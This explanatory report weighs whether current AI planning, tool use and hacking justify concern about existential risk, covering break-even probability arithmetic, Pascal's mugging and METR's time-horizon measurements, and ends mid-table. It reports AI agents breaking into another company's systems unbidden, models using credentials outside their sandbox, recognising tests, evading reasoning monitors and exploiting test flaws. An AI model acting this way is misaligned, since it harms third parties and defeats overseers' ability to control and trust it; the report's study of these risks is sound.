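# Do current AI systems plan, use tools and hack well enough to make existential risk a serious concern?

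## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or some other disaster from which humanity never recovers. The idea is older than the technology, and the writers who developed it had no dangerous machine to cite as evidence. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would soon far surpass human intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

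On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. In one sentence, it called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability or date and proposed no measures. Critics replied that AI companies stood to gain from an exaggerated picture of their products, and that scientists should attend to existing harms.

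The signatories were mostly arguing about systems that did not yet exist. As of late 2026, AI systems carry out long software projects with little help and find flaws in widely used programs, and in July 2026 some that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The question is whether these abilities to plan, use tools and hack give a good reason to take existential risk seriously. Answering it requires an inference from things people can observe to an event nobody has observed.

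### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The Black Death was one of the worst things that ever happened to people, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because Europe recovered after losing a large part of its population. A cyberattack that cut off a continent's electricity for a month would not be one either. A worldwide totalitarian regime with surveillance good enough that nobody could ever overthrow it would be one, even if hardly anyone died.

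The distinction matters because evidence about hacking bears most directly on recoverable disasters. Getting from "this system could shut down hospitals" to "this system could end humanity" takes several more steps, which need their own support. An existential catastrophe could also be gradual, however. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates *decisive* risks, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, from *accumulative* ones, in which a series of connected disruptions weakens society until it collapses. Hacking could plausibly contribute to either.

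### Models, agents and what surrounds them

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. GPT-6.2 Astra is one, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it one. At the start of December 2026, its main rivals are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 family. All three companies released new flagships within ten days of one another, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The models are also close in ability. Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting leads the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models by their results on a set of tests, but at the next setting down the leaders tie at 62 points, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

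An *AI agent* is a model that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next action. An agent repairing a program, for example, reads the code, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries something else. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense, even if it uses the same model.

The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In the repair example, the harness passes the model's commands to a real computer and returns the error message. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, calls the harness scaffolding. A test score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. The harness also affects how much damage a failure can do. Bengio and colleagues point out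 that an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities a customer-service chatbot lacks, such as creating new computing resources for itself or copying out a model's parameters.

*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a deployed model will do for its users. Anthropic's two newest models, for example, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable's filters block requests to write attack code or probe a network for weaknesses, and an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

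So what a model can do differs from what a subscriber can get it to do, and the two can move in opposite directions. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits so much that it admits the newer model is less useful for permitted security work.

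Safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and remove its refusals, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy. None of November's flagship models is open-weight, but Anthropic says that other parties train their own models on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale, which can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

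### What a system can do and what it tends to do

*Capability* is what a system can do, and *propensity* is what it tends to do without being asked. Anthropic measured both in Mythos 5.2, and Help Net Security reports results that show why a measurement of one cannot replace a measurement of the other.

To measure capability, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software flaws that others had already published, and the model rediscovered 89.6% of them. To measure propensity, the company gave it more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment that an AI system is supposed to stay inside. Most of these tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

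Over the same period the models got better at finding flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1 in its own scans. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The drop in measured propensity from 39% to 3.1% may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

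The same distinction separates two routes to harm. *Misuse* is harm that people direct an AI to do, such as when a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. *Loss of control* is harm that an AI causes without its operators' direction and that they cannot stop, such as when an agent copies itself onto computers its developer cannot reach. OpenAI treats the two as separate problems, listing misuse by people alongside unauthorised behaviour by the model in safety documentation quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

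Misuse requires a capable model, a person who intends harm and a way around the safeguards. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, but only if the system has a propensity for harmful behaviour and its operators fail to stop it. The July break-in meets only part of the definition of loss of control. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack the company Hugging Face, and OpenAI realised what had happened only afterwards, but the agents did not stay outside its control.

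### Three grades of seriousness

People who argue over whether to take the risk "seriously" often have different things in mind. Three grades are worth keeping apart.

The lowest level of concern is that the risk is *worth studying*, meaning that governments and universities should pay some people to work out whether it is real, as they do for asteroid impacts. The survey by Bengio and colleagues is an example of this research. A person can support such research while thinking the danger very unlikely.

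Next, the risk may be *worth modest precautions*, meaning measures that leave AI development largely unchanged. Outside testers examine a model before release, companies vet the customers who want its hacking abilities, and automated monitors watch for patterns of abuse. Honest security researchers still lose some help whenever a filter blocks them by mistake. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, which gives some idea of how much help they were losing.

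The highest grade is that the risk is *worth costly restrictions*, meaning restrictions that give up large benefits or slow the whole field. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. If the danger is not real, such a ban would deprive the world of a great deal for nothing.

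Some measures do not fit clearly into one grade. While training its November models, Anthropic deliberately limited their gains in certain research skills that could speed up AI development. How much Anthropic gave up depends on what the models could otherwise have done, which outsiders cannot easily determine.

### The inference in three premises

Set out in steps, the argument from today's systems to action looks like this:

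1. Frontier AI systems can plan, use tools and hack.
2. These abilities could contribute to an existential catastrophe, either now or after foreseeable progress.
3. The resulting probability is high enough to pass the bar for some action.

If all three hold, that action is warranted.

Premise 1 is about existing machines, so people can test it, but the answer is a matter of degree because these systems can hack some targets but not all. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. Yet in the tests that Infobae describes, no model breached a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

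Premise 2 is that present abilities or foreseeable progress could contribute to a catastrophe, and these two claims need different evidence. The claim about present abilities depends on evidence about present systems and about how many other things would have to go wrong. The claim about foreseeable progress needs a reason to think that later systems will resemble today's in the ways that matter. To contribute to a catastrophe, hacking only has to make one more likely, even if it would not be sufficient by itself.

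Premise 3 depends on whether a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, is high enough to justify a particular action. More burdensome actions require a higher credence, so the argument can justify outside testing without justifying a ban. A reader who rejects the argument might still worry about AI for other reasons, such as its potential to help people make biological weapons.

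### Three positions

Some people think the evidence is already strong enough to make existential risk a serious concern. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that there would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion from what the companies publish. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's most capable release for cybersecurity tasks. In some tests it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it shows more signs of recognising when it is being evaluated. He doubts that OpenAI's precautions would be enough when it mattered most. People who hold this view think that weak forms of the capabilities and behaviours that could lead to a loss of control already exist, and that waiting for stronger forms means waiting too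 long. Several company executives had also endorsed slowing development for safety reasons by the time the Associated Press published *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026).

Others accept most of these facts but see only a security problem. The best-known proponents of this view are probably Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University who describe AI as a "normal technology". Yann LeCun, another prominent computer scientist, offers an argument that supports it: even a superintelligent machine would have no desire to preserve itself unless someone programmed it to. If he is right, a hacking model is a tool, and the concern is who uses it. Timnit Gebru, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, objects to the emphasis on AI agency itself, especially when it comes from people who have invested billions in the companies concerned. Defenders can also use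 the same tools as attackers, which speeds up the normal process of finding and fixing bugs. Mozilla has spent the year hardening Firefox with successive Claude models, and its engineers say each round has left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

The remaining position is that present systems are poor evidence either way, because the argument always concerned later ones. Bostrom's book was about machines that greatly exceed people in virtually every field. How well a present model hacks or handles simple tasks does not show whether such machines would be controllable or safe. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, calls the risk from existing models "low" but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Most of that estimate must come from reasoning about systems that nobody has built. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. In February 2026, before the summer's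 break-in, they judged that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but they found too little evidence to determine whether or how those systems' capabilities and propensities would scale into such a risk later.

This report must first set the bar for "well enough", because anyone who starts with the hacking results will be tempted to set it to match them. It then examines Premise 1 by covering planning, tool use and hacking in turn, with controlled tests before the break-ins of 2026. Premise 2 raises two separate questions, which are what else a catastrophe would require and how much we can infer about future systems from today's. After that, the report turns to the decision, which people have to make without knowing the probability precisely.

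## How likely a catastrophe must be before it warrants action

The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024), calls this a basic principle of risk management and complains that well-qualified people forget it when the subject is AI. He mainly criticizes a *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed other risks. Price used to direct a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he is hardly neutral, but the principle does not depend on anything about AI.

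His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose one, but it lost two in 135 missions.

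With AI the possible loss is eight billion people rather than seven people, so Price looks for a much stricter safety standard and picks commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the risk that people might accept from AI that threatens the species.

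The benchmark is too crude to settle much. It is a rate per flight, and nobody knows what the AI equivalent of a flight is. It could be one model release, a year of development or the whole transition to superhuman machines. Airlines also reached this rate by spending heavily on safety for decades, so it reflects how much safety they managed to buy, and they might well have paid for more.

Price also concludes that those who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk bear the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing one does far more harm than wrongly worrying about it. If an expert is 99% sure that AI will not destroy humanity, the remaining 1% is still 100,000 times the aviation figure.

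This is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but deciding how much to pay to reduce it also requires some arithmetic.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has probability p if nobody acts. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk, which lowers the probability from p to p(1 − r). On average, then, the precaution prevents a loss of p × r × L. It pays for itself when this is greater than C, which means when

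p > C / (rL)

If we value the life of each of the eight billion people now alive at $1 million, purely for illustration, L in the formula is $8 quadrillion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal paper, similarly multiplies the value of one life by the world's population to assess the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth.

| Cost of the precaution | Share of the risk it removes | Probability above which it pays |
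|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | 1 in 40,000 |
| $100 billion | 1% | 1 in 800 |
| $10 trillion | 50% | 1 in 400 |
| $10 trillion | 1% | 12.5% |

The catastrophe is the same in every row, yet the thresholds differ by a factor of 5,000. Someone who thinks the probability is 1 in 1,000 should buy only the first of the four precautions, while someone who thinks it is 10% should buy only the first three. The probability at which AI risk warrants action therefore depends on the precaution being proposed.

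A measure's effectiveness matters as much as the probability of catastrophe, because the two are multiplied together. Doubling r halves the probability needed to justify the measure, which helps its case as much as doubling p would. Public argument is mostly about p. But a restriction that one country adopts and its rivals ignore might remove very little of the risk, and then even a frightening probability would not justify large sacrifices.

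Economists who have worked on the question find that large sums are worth spending, though the amounts also depend on r. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. (Using that value for everyone in the world would lower each threshold in the table tenfold.) At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, he estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year on catastrophic AI risk could be justified, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile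 even if future generations are given no weight.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a higher figure. Even at a 1% risk, which the paper uses to represent the low estimates of sceptics such as Yann LeCun, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk. However, the calculation assumes that this spending makes a good outcome certain (r = 100% in the formula above). No known safety measure comes close to this, so the result is better read as the most that perfect safety would be worth than as a budget for available safety research.

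All these calculations leave out people not yet born. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory by Christian Tarsney, quotes Nick Bostrom's estimate that civilisation could eventually support the equivalent of 10<sup>52</sup> human lives. If each life is valued at $1 million, the threshold for the $10 trillion precaution that removes 1% of the risk falls from 12.5% to about 1 in 10<sup>43</sup>. Nobody could be confident that the probability of catastrophe was lower than that, so evidence about what AI systems can do would hardly matter. Almost any precaution would be justified, whether against AI or almost anything else that might conceivably end humanity.

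### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom himself wrote the best-known warning about this kind of reasoning, a dialogue called *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal admits a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep such a promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal still refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to produce that much than 100 livres.

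The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however generous, and Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this, the mugger offers him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day. On average, Pascal would gain 100 days for the one he gives up. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

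The break-even formula also implies that Pascal should pay, because his credence is 100 times the threshold. If the formula implies that we should pay a man who is obviously lying, perhaps we should not trust it about AI either.

One reply is that Pascal went wrong by committing himself to a probability before he heard the size of the promise. In the first round, his credence fell as the offer grew, which protected him. Someone who hears about an enormous danger can likewise demand better reasons for larger claims. This works less well when the large number comes from a reasonable assumption about the future instead of a stranger's promise. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue, the mugger asks only for a pint and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action affects it.

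The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a more drastic solution in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019): we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. His own cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Pascal's credence is below that, so under this rule he would keep his wallet.

Any such cut-off is arbitrary, and people can get around it by dividing a risk into small pieces. The forum post *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of crossing a road without looking both ways, which adds a risk of serious injury of perhaps 8 in a million each time. A person who ignored risks of that size would never look, and the danger would add up over a lifetime of crossings. Treating a possibility as having zero probability also affects unrelated choices. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who does this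 would refuse any bet on that possibility, even at very favorable odds.

Hayden Wilkinson takes the opposite side in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022). He defends *fanaticism*, the view that for any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make a gamble on it better than a modest gain that is certain. Wilkinson admits that this sounds absurd. In his main example, fanaticism implies that it is better to fund research with a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future than to spend $2,000 on bednets that would certainly prevent one death from malaria.

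He thinks the alternatives are worse. A story about the devil illustrates one reason. The devil visits a woman with one year to live and offers her a 0.999 probability of ten happy years, and otherwise immediate death. She accepts. He then offers a hundred years for another 0.1% cut in her chances, and she accepts again. After 50,000 such trades, she has less than a 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> chance of surviving the night. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has to accept this ending, refuse one of the trades even though each looks worth taking, or deny that a chain of improvements adds up to an improvement.

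Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a simple version of another of Wilkinson's arguments, which concerns events nobody can affect. Someone must choose between one happy life for certain and a tiny chance of a huge number. A distant planet has an unknown number of happy inhabitants, possibly none, and the gamble pays off exactly when that planet is empty. With the right probabilities, the gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching any total number of happy lives in the universe, and a better chance of reaching most totals. Refusing it then seems irrational, so someone who prefers the certain life when thinking about Earth alone has to change their mind because of a planet they cannot influence.

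Kosonen describes gambles with unlimited prizes in which fanatics, too, choose badly, paying to keep something they could have kept for free. She calls the debate inconclusive. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* takes a middle position. It argues that evidence is usually too coarse to distinguish between minuscule probabilities, which can be a good reason to round them to zero. On this view, the cut-off depends on the quality of the evidence, so it is less arbitrary than a fixed number.

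The case for AI precautions does not depend on settling this philosophical question. The lowest threshold in the table is 1 in 40,000, and people routinely guard against much less likely events. Pilots practise for jet engine failures, which happen about once in 400,000 flight hours, and astronomers look for asteroids although a planet-killing impact has a probability of about 1 in a million or less per century. The same forum post suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging should not apply to any risk of 1 in a million or more. The problem is serious mainly for people who multiply a very small probability by 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

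Price accepts that the mugging is a reasonable objection to his principle in general but says it is irrelevant to AI, where "claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström similarly says he has no interest in arguments like Pascal's, and he puts the existential risk from AI over the next century near 10%.

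If these estimates are even roughly right, the comparison with the mugger fails. But Price's word is "claimed", and a claim can be badly wrong even when many people share it, so the reply depends on whether any estimate of p deserves trust. The reply also leaves out r. If the risk is 10% and a research project would remove one part in 100 million of it, the project has a 1 in a billion chance of making the difference, which is again a very small probability. The project may still be a good use of money, since with L at $8 quadrillion it would be worth up to $8 million. A high p alone would not show this, because the project's value also depends on r and L.

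### Costs and false alarms

Price's reply also leaves out the downside of acting. So far C has looked like money that governments could spend on something else, but for a strong precaution the largest part of C may be the good that AI would otherwise have done. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise have arrived much earlier and cured major diseases, some people it could have saved would die during the delay.

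In 2025 slides, Jones estimates how much risk of extinction people should accept for the benefits of AI. In the model, society chooses whether to develop AI that would bring 10% annual growth but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. People who value extra income fairly highly should accept a risk of up to 33%. For more risk-averse people, the limit falls to 2% or less, because those who already live comfortably gain little from more consumption and would lose a lot by dying. But if AI also halves death rates, even the more cautious people should accept about 25%, because they care much more about their overall chance of dying than about whether the cause is cancer or AI.

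Bostrom (2026) now argues in a similar way. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people alive today, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In his simplest model, a probability of up to 97% is acceptable if the survivors could expect to live 1,400 years. Readers should be suspicious of this model because, by the same arithmetic, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity on purpose so that the other 3% could live that long. Bostrom also says in a post about the paper that it leaves out the perspective of minimising existential risk, which any overall judgement would have to include.

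The break-even formula can include these costs. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would halve that number, a one-year delay would result in 30 million more deaths, a loss of $30 trillion at the value used above. A one-year delay that removes 10% of the risk is then worthwhile only if p is above 3.75%, and one that removes 1% only if p is above 37.5%. If superintelligence would prevent few deaths in its first years, the loss is much smaller, and so is the p needed to justify a delay. People who agree on p can therefore disagree about a delay because they differ on the benefits of a successful AI or on what researchers would achieve with the extra year.

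A precaution can also create risks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that safe and powerful AI could automate measures against other catastrophes. Suppose a restriction removes 1% of a 5% AI risk, or 0.05 percentage points. If it also leaves the world less able to stop an engineered pandemic, and so adds 0.1 points to the pandemic risk, it does more harm than good. A reader of the forum post on small probabilities suggested ignoring any reasoning that supports an action and its opposite equally well. This test is useful for proposals that could just as easily increase risk as reduce it. It doesn't count against measures such as outside testing, which are unlikely to make AI more dangerous.

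Even good precautions usually turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose the probability is 1 in 40,000 and the world spends $100 billion on the first measure in the table. There is a 39,999 in 40,000 chance that no catastrophe was coming. The spending can still be reasonable, as fire insurance is for a house that never burns, but the public will see the cost and probably no benefit. Money spent on one danger is also unavailable for others. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) therefore recommends that, before acting on a large product of probability and impact, people have a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact and a survey of other hypotheses for which that product is as large.

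False alarms also limit what Price can conclude about the burden of proof. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with courts. Doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas courts put the burden on the prosecution and let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. Price treats AI like the emergency room. That seems right for testing a model before release, where a false alarm causes a delay and costs some money. A worldwide ban is closer to a conviction, because a false alarm could deprive billions of people of medicines and wealth for years. Those who propose a ban have to show that the danger is probable enough and that the ban would remove a large share of it.

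## Judging whether AI systems can plan

Planning means working out in advance which actions will lead to a goal, and changing them when something goes wrong. Without this ability, an AI system could do little lasting damage unless someone directed it. It might take one harmful action, but it could not follow it with the many others needed to keep people from stopping it.

People who argue about whether AI can plan often have different abilities in mind. Some mean solving a formal puzzle whose rules are all known. Others mean keeping a long project on course, or finding a strategy in an unfamiliar setting where nobody has explained the rules or the goal. The evidence is different for each ability.

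### Puzzles with known rules

Planning programs are much older than language models. They take a starting position, a list of allowed actions and a goal, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Even a tiny problem can be difficult when parts of the goal interfere with each other, and a good planner has to account for this. Suppose blocks A and B stand on a table, with block C on top of A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that starts by getting A onto B has to take A off again before it can put B on C. One that starts by putting B on C leaves A trapped at the bottom of the pile. The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, and finally A on B.

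*PlanBench* (Valmeekam 2022) tested language models on the kinds of problems used in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. Most earlier claims about planning by language models relied on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell planning from memory. A model that produces a good plan for a birthday party, for example, may just be repeating one from its training data. Even the best models of the time did poorly on PlanBench, including at the basic task of producing a plan that worked.

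Subbarao Kambhampati, who like Valmeekam worked at Arizona State University, drew a more general conclusion. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves, but can usefully suggest plans if a separate program checks each one and reliably catches mistakes. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) repeats his explanation of why the models sometimes seem to plan successfully. Either the parts of the goal did not interfere with each other, or a person did the difficult part by asking for new plans until one looked right.

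In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a similar failure in *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) compared them with standard models on four puzzles that could be made larger by adding disks, checkers, blocks or travellers who had to cross a river. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well or better, with less computation. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size.

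*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a rebuttal whose author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributes the models' failures to the tests. Some of the puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them. Others needed answers longer than the models could write. In the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, from 127 with 7 disks to 32,767 with 15, but the same simple rule produces them all. A longer solution isn't necessarily harder to find, and the rebuttal argues that such tests cannot distinguish "reasoning from typing".

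The rebuttal removes much of the evidence for a fundamental limit on reasoning, but it does not show that the models could have solved all the large puzzles. A model that knows the rule but loses its place after several hundred moves still has a weakness when it works without tools. An agent with a computer, however, can write a short program to make the moves.

Newer models also do far better without that help. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* described tests in which GPT-6 Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It scored close to the maximum and did much better than earlier models on every puzzle task. By a rough estimate, it solves half of the problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

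Kambhampati's arrangement has become a normal way to use these models. A coding agent proposes a change, and automated tests show whether the program still works. In mathematics, software called Lean checks every step of a formal proof. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

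Whether the model could produce such plans without checking programs matters little for existential risk, because a dangerous agent could use those programs too. It matters much more whether a good check exists for the task. Code can be checked by running it, but no program can determine in advance whether an agent's operators will become suspicious.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, began measuring the length of tasks because of how agents were failing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that they seemed to struggle with stringing many actions together more than with the individual steps. The resulting measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR calculates it as follows:

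1. It collects tasks that a computer can score, almost all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. One eight-hour task, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics processor.
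2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates.
3. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Human reviewers then examine suspicious runs for cheating.
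4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. It finds the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 1/2. The curve uses the logarithm of t, so going from 10 minutes to 20 minutes counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20 hours.

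A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes another fault, so choosing the next step requires remembering what has already been tried.

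*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A system needs both to carry out a plan, so the measure is relevant to planning, though it also captures technical skill.

### What METR has found

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% time horizon of about two seconds. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, a figure also reported in *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026). For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR said only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

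Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that. If a model passes nearly all the shorter tasks, the estimate depends on a few long ones, and a different result on one or two of them can change it by many hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable. Longer tasks are also slow to add, because timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a full working week.

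METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model often exploited flaws in a test rather than doing the task. When METR counted those runs as failures, the time horizon was 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest probably understates the model's ability, because it could presumably have completed some of the tasks honestly. The highest counts tasks as successes even though the model never did them. Finding a loophole also takes some planning, but the tests were not meant to measure that kind.

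On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). However, the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so the task lengths are less certain than before.

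Even the older figures are less exact than they look. METR's first set of tasks gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set. METR also averages human times from successful attempts only, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who gave up might have needed much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that taking failed attempts into account raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error of that size affected GPT-6 Astra's result, its time horizon of a 40-hour week could really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

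These errors do not undermine the broad finding, because a factor of 2.3 is tiny compared with the difference between two seconds and many hours, though it is large when comparing two rival models. How fast the figure will keep growing is a separate question.

### Reliability and real work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objects that success half the time is a poor standard. Accounting, for example, requires much higher reliability.

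METR also publishes 80% time horizons, and Claude Mythos Preview's was 3 hours 6 minutes. If we take its 50% horizon to be exactly 16 hours, these two points determine the curve, with a steepness k of about 0.84. The formula then gives a task length for any success rate.

| Success rate | Odds of success | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
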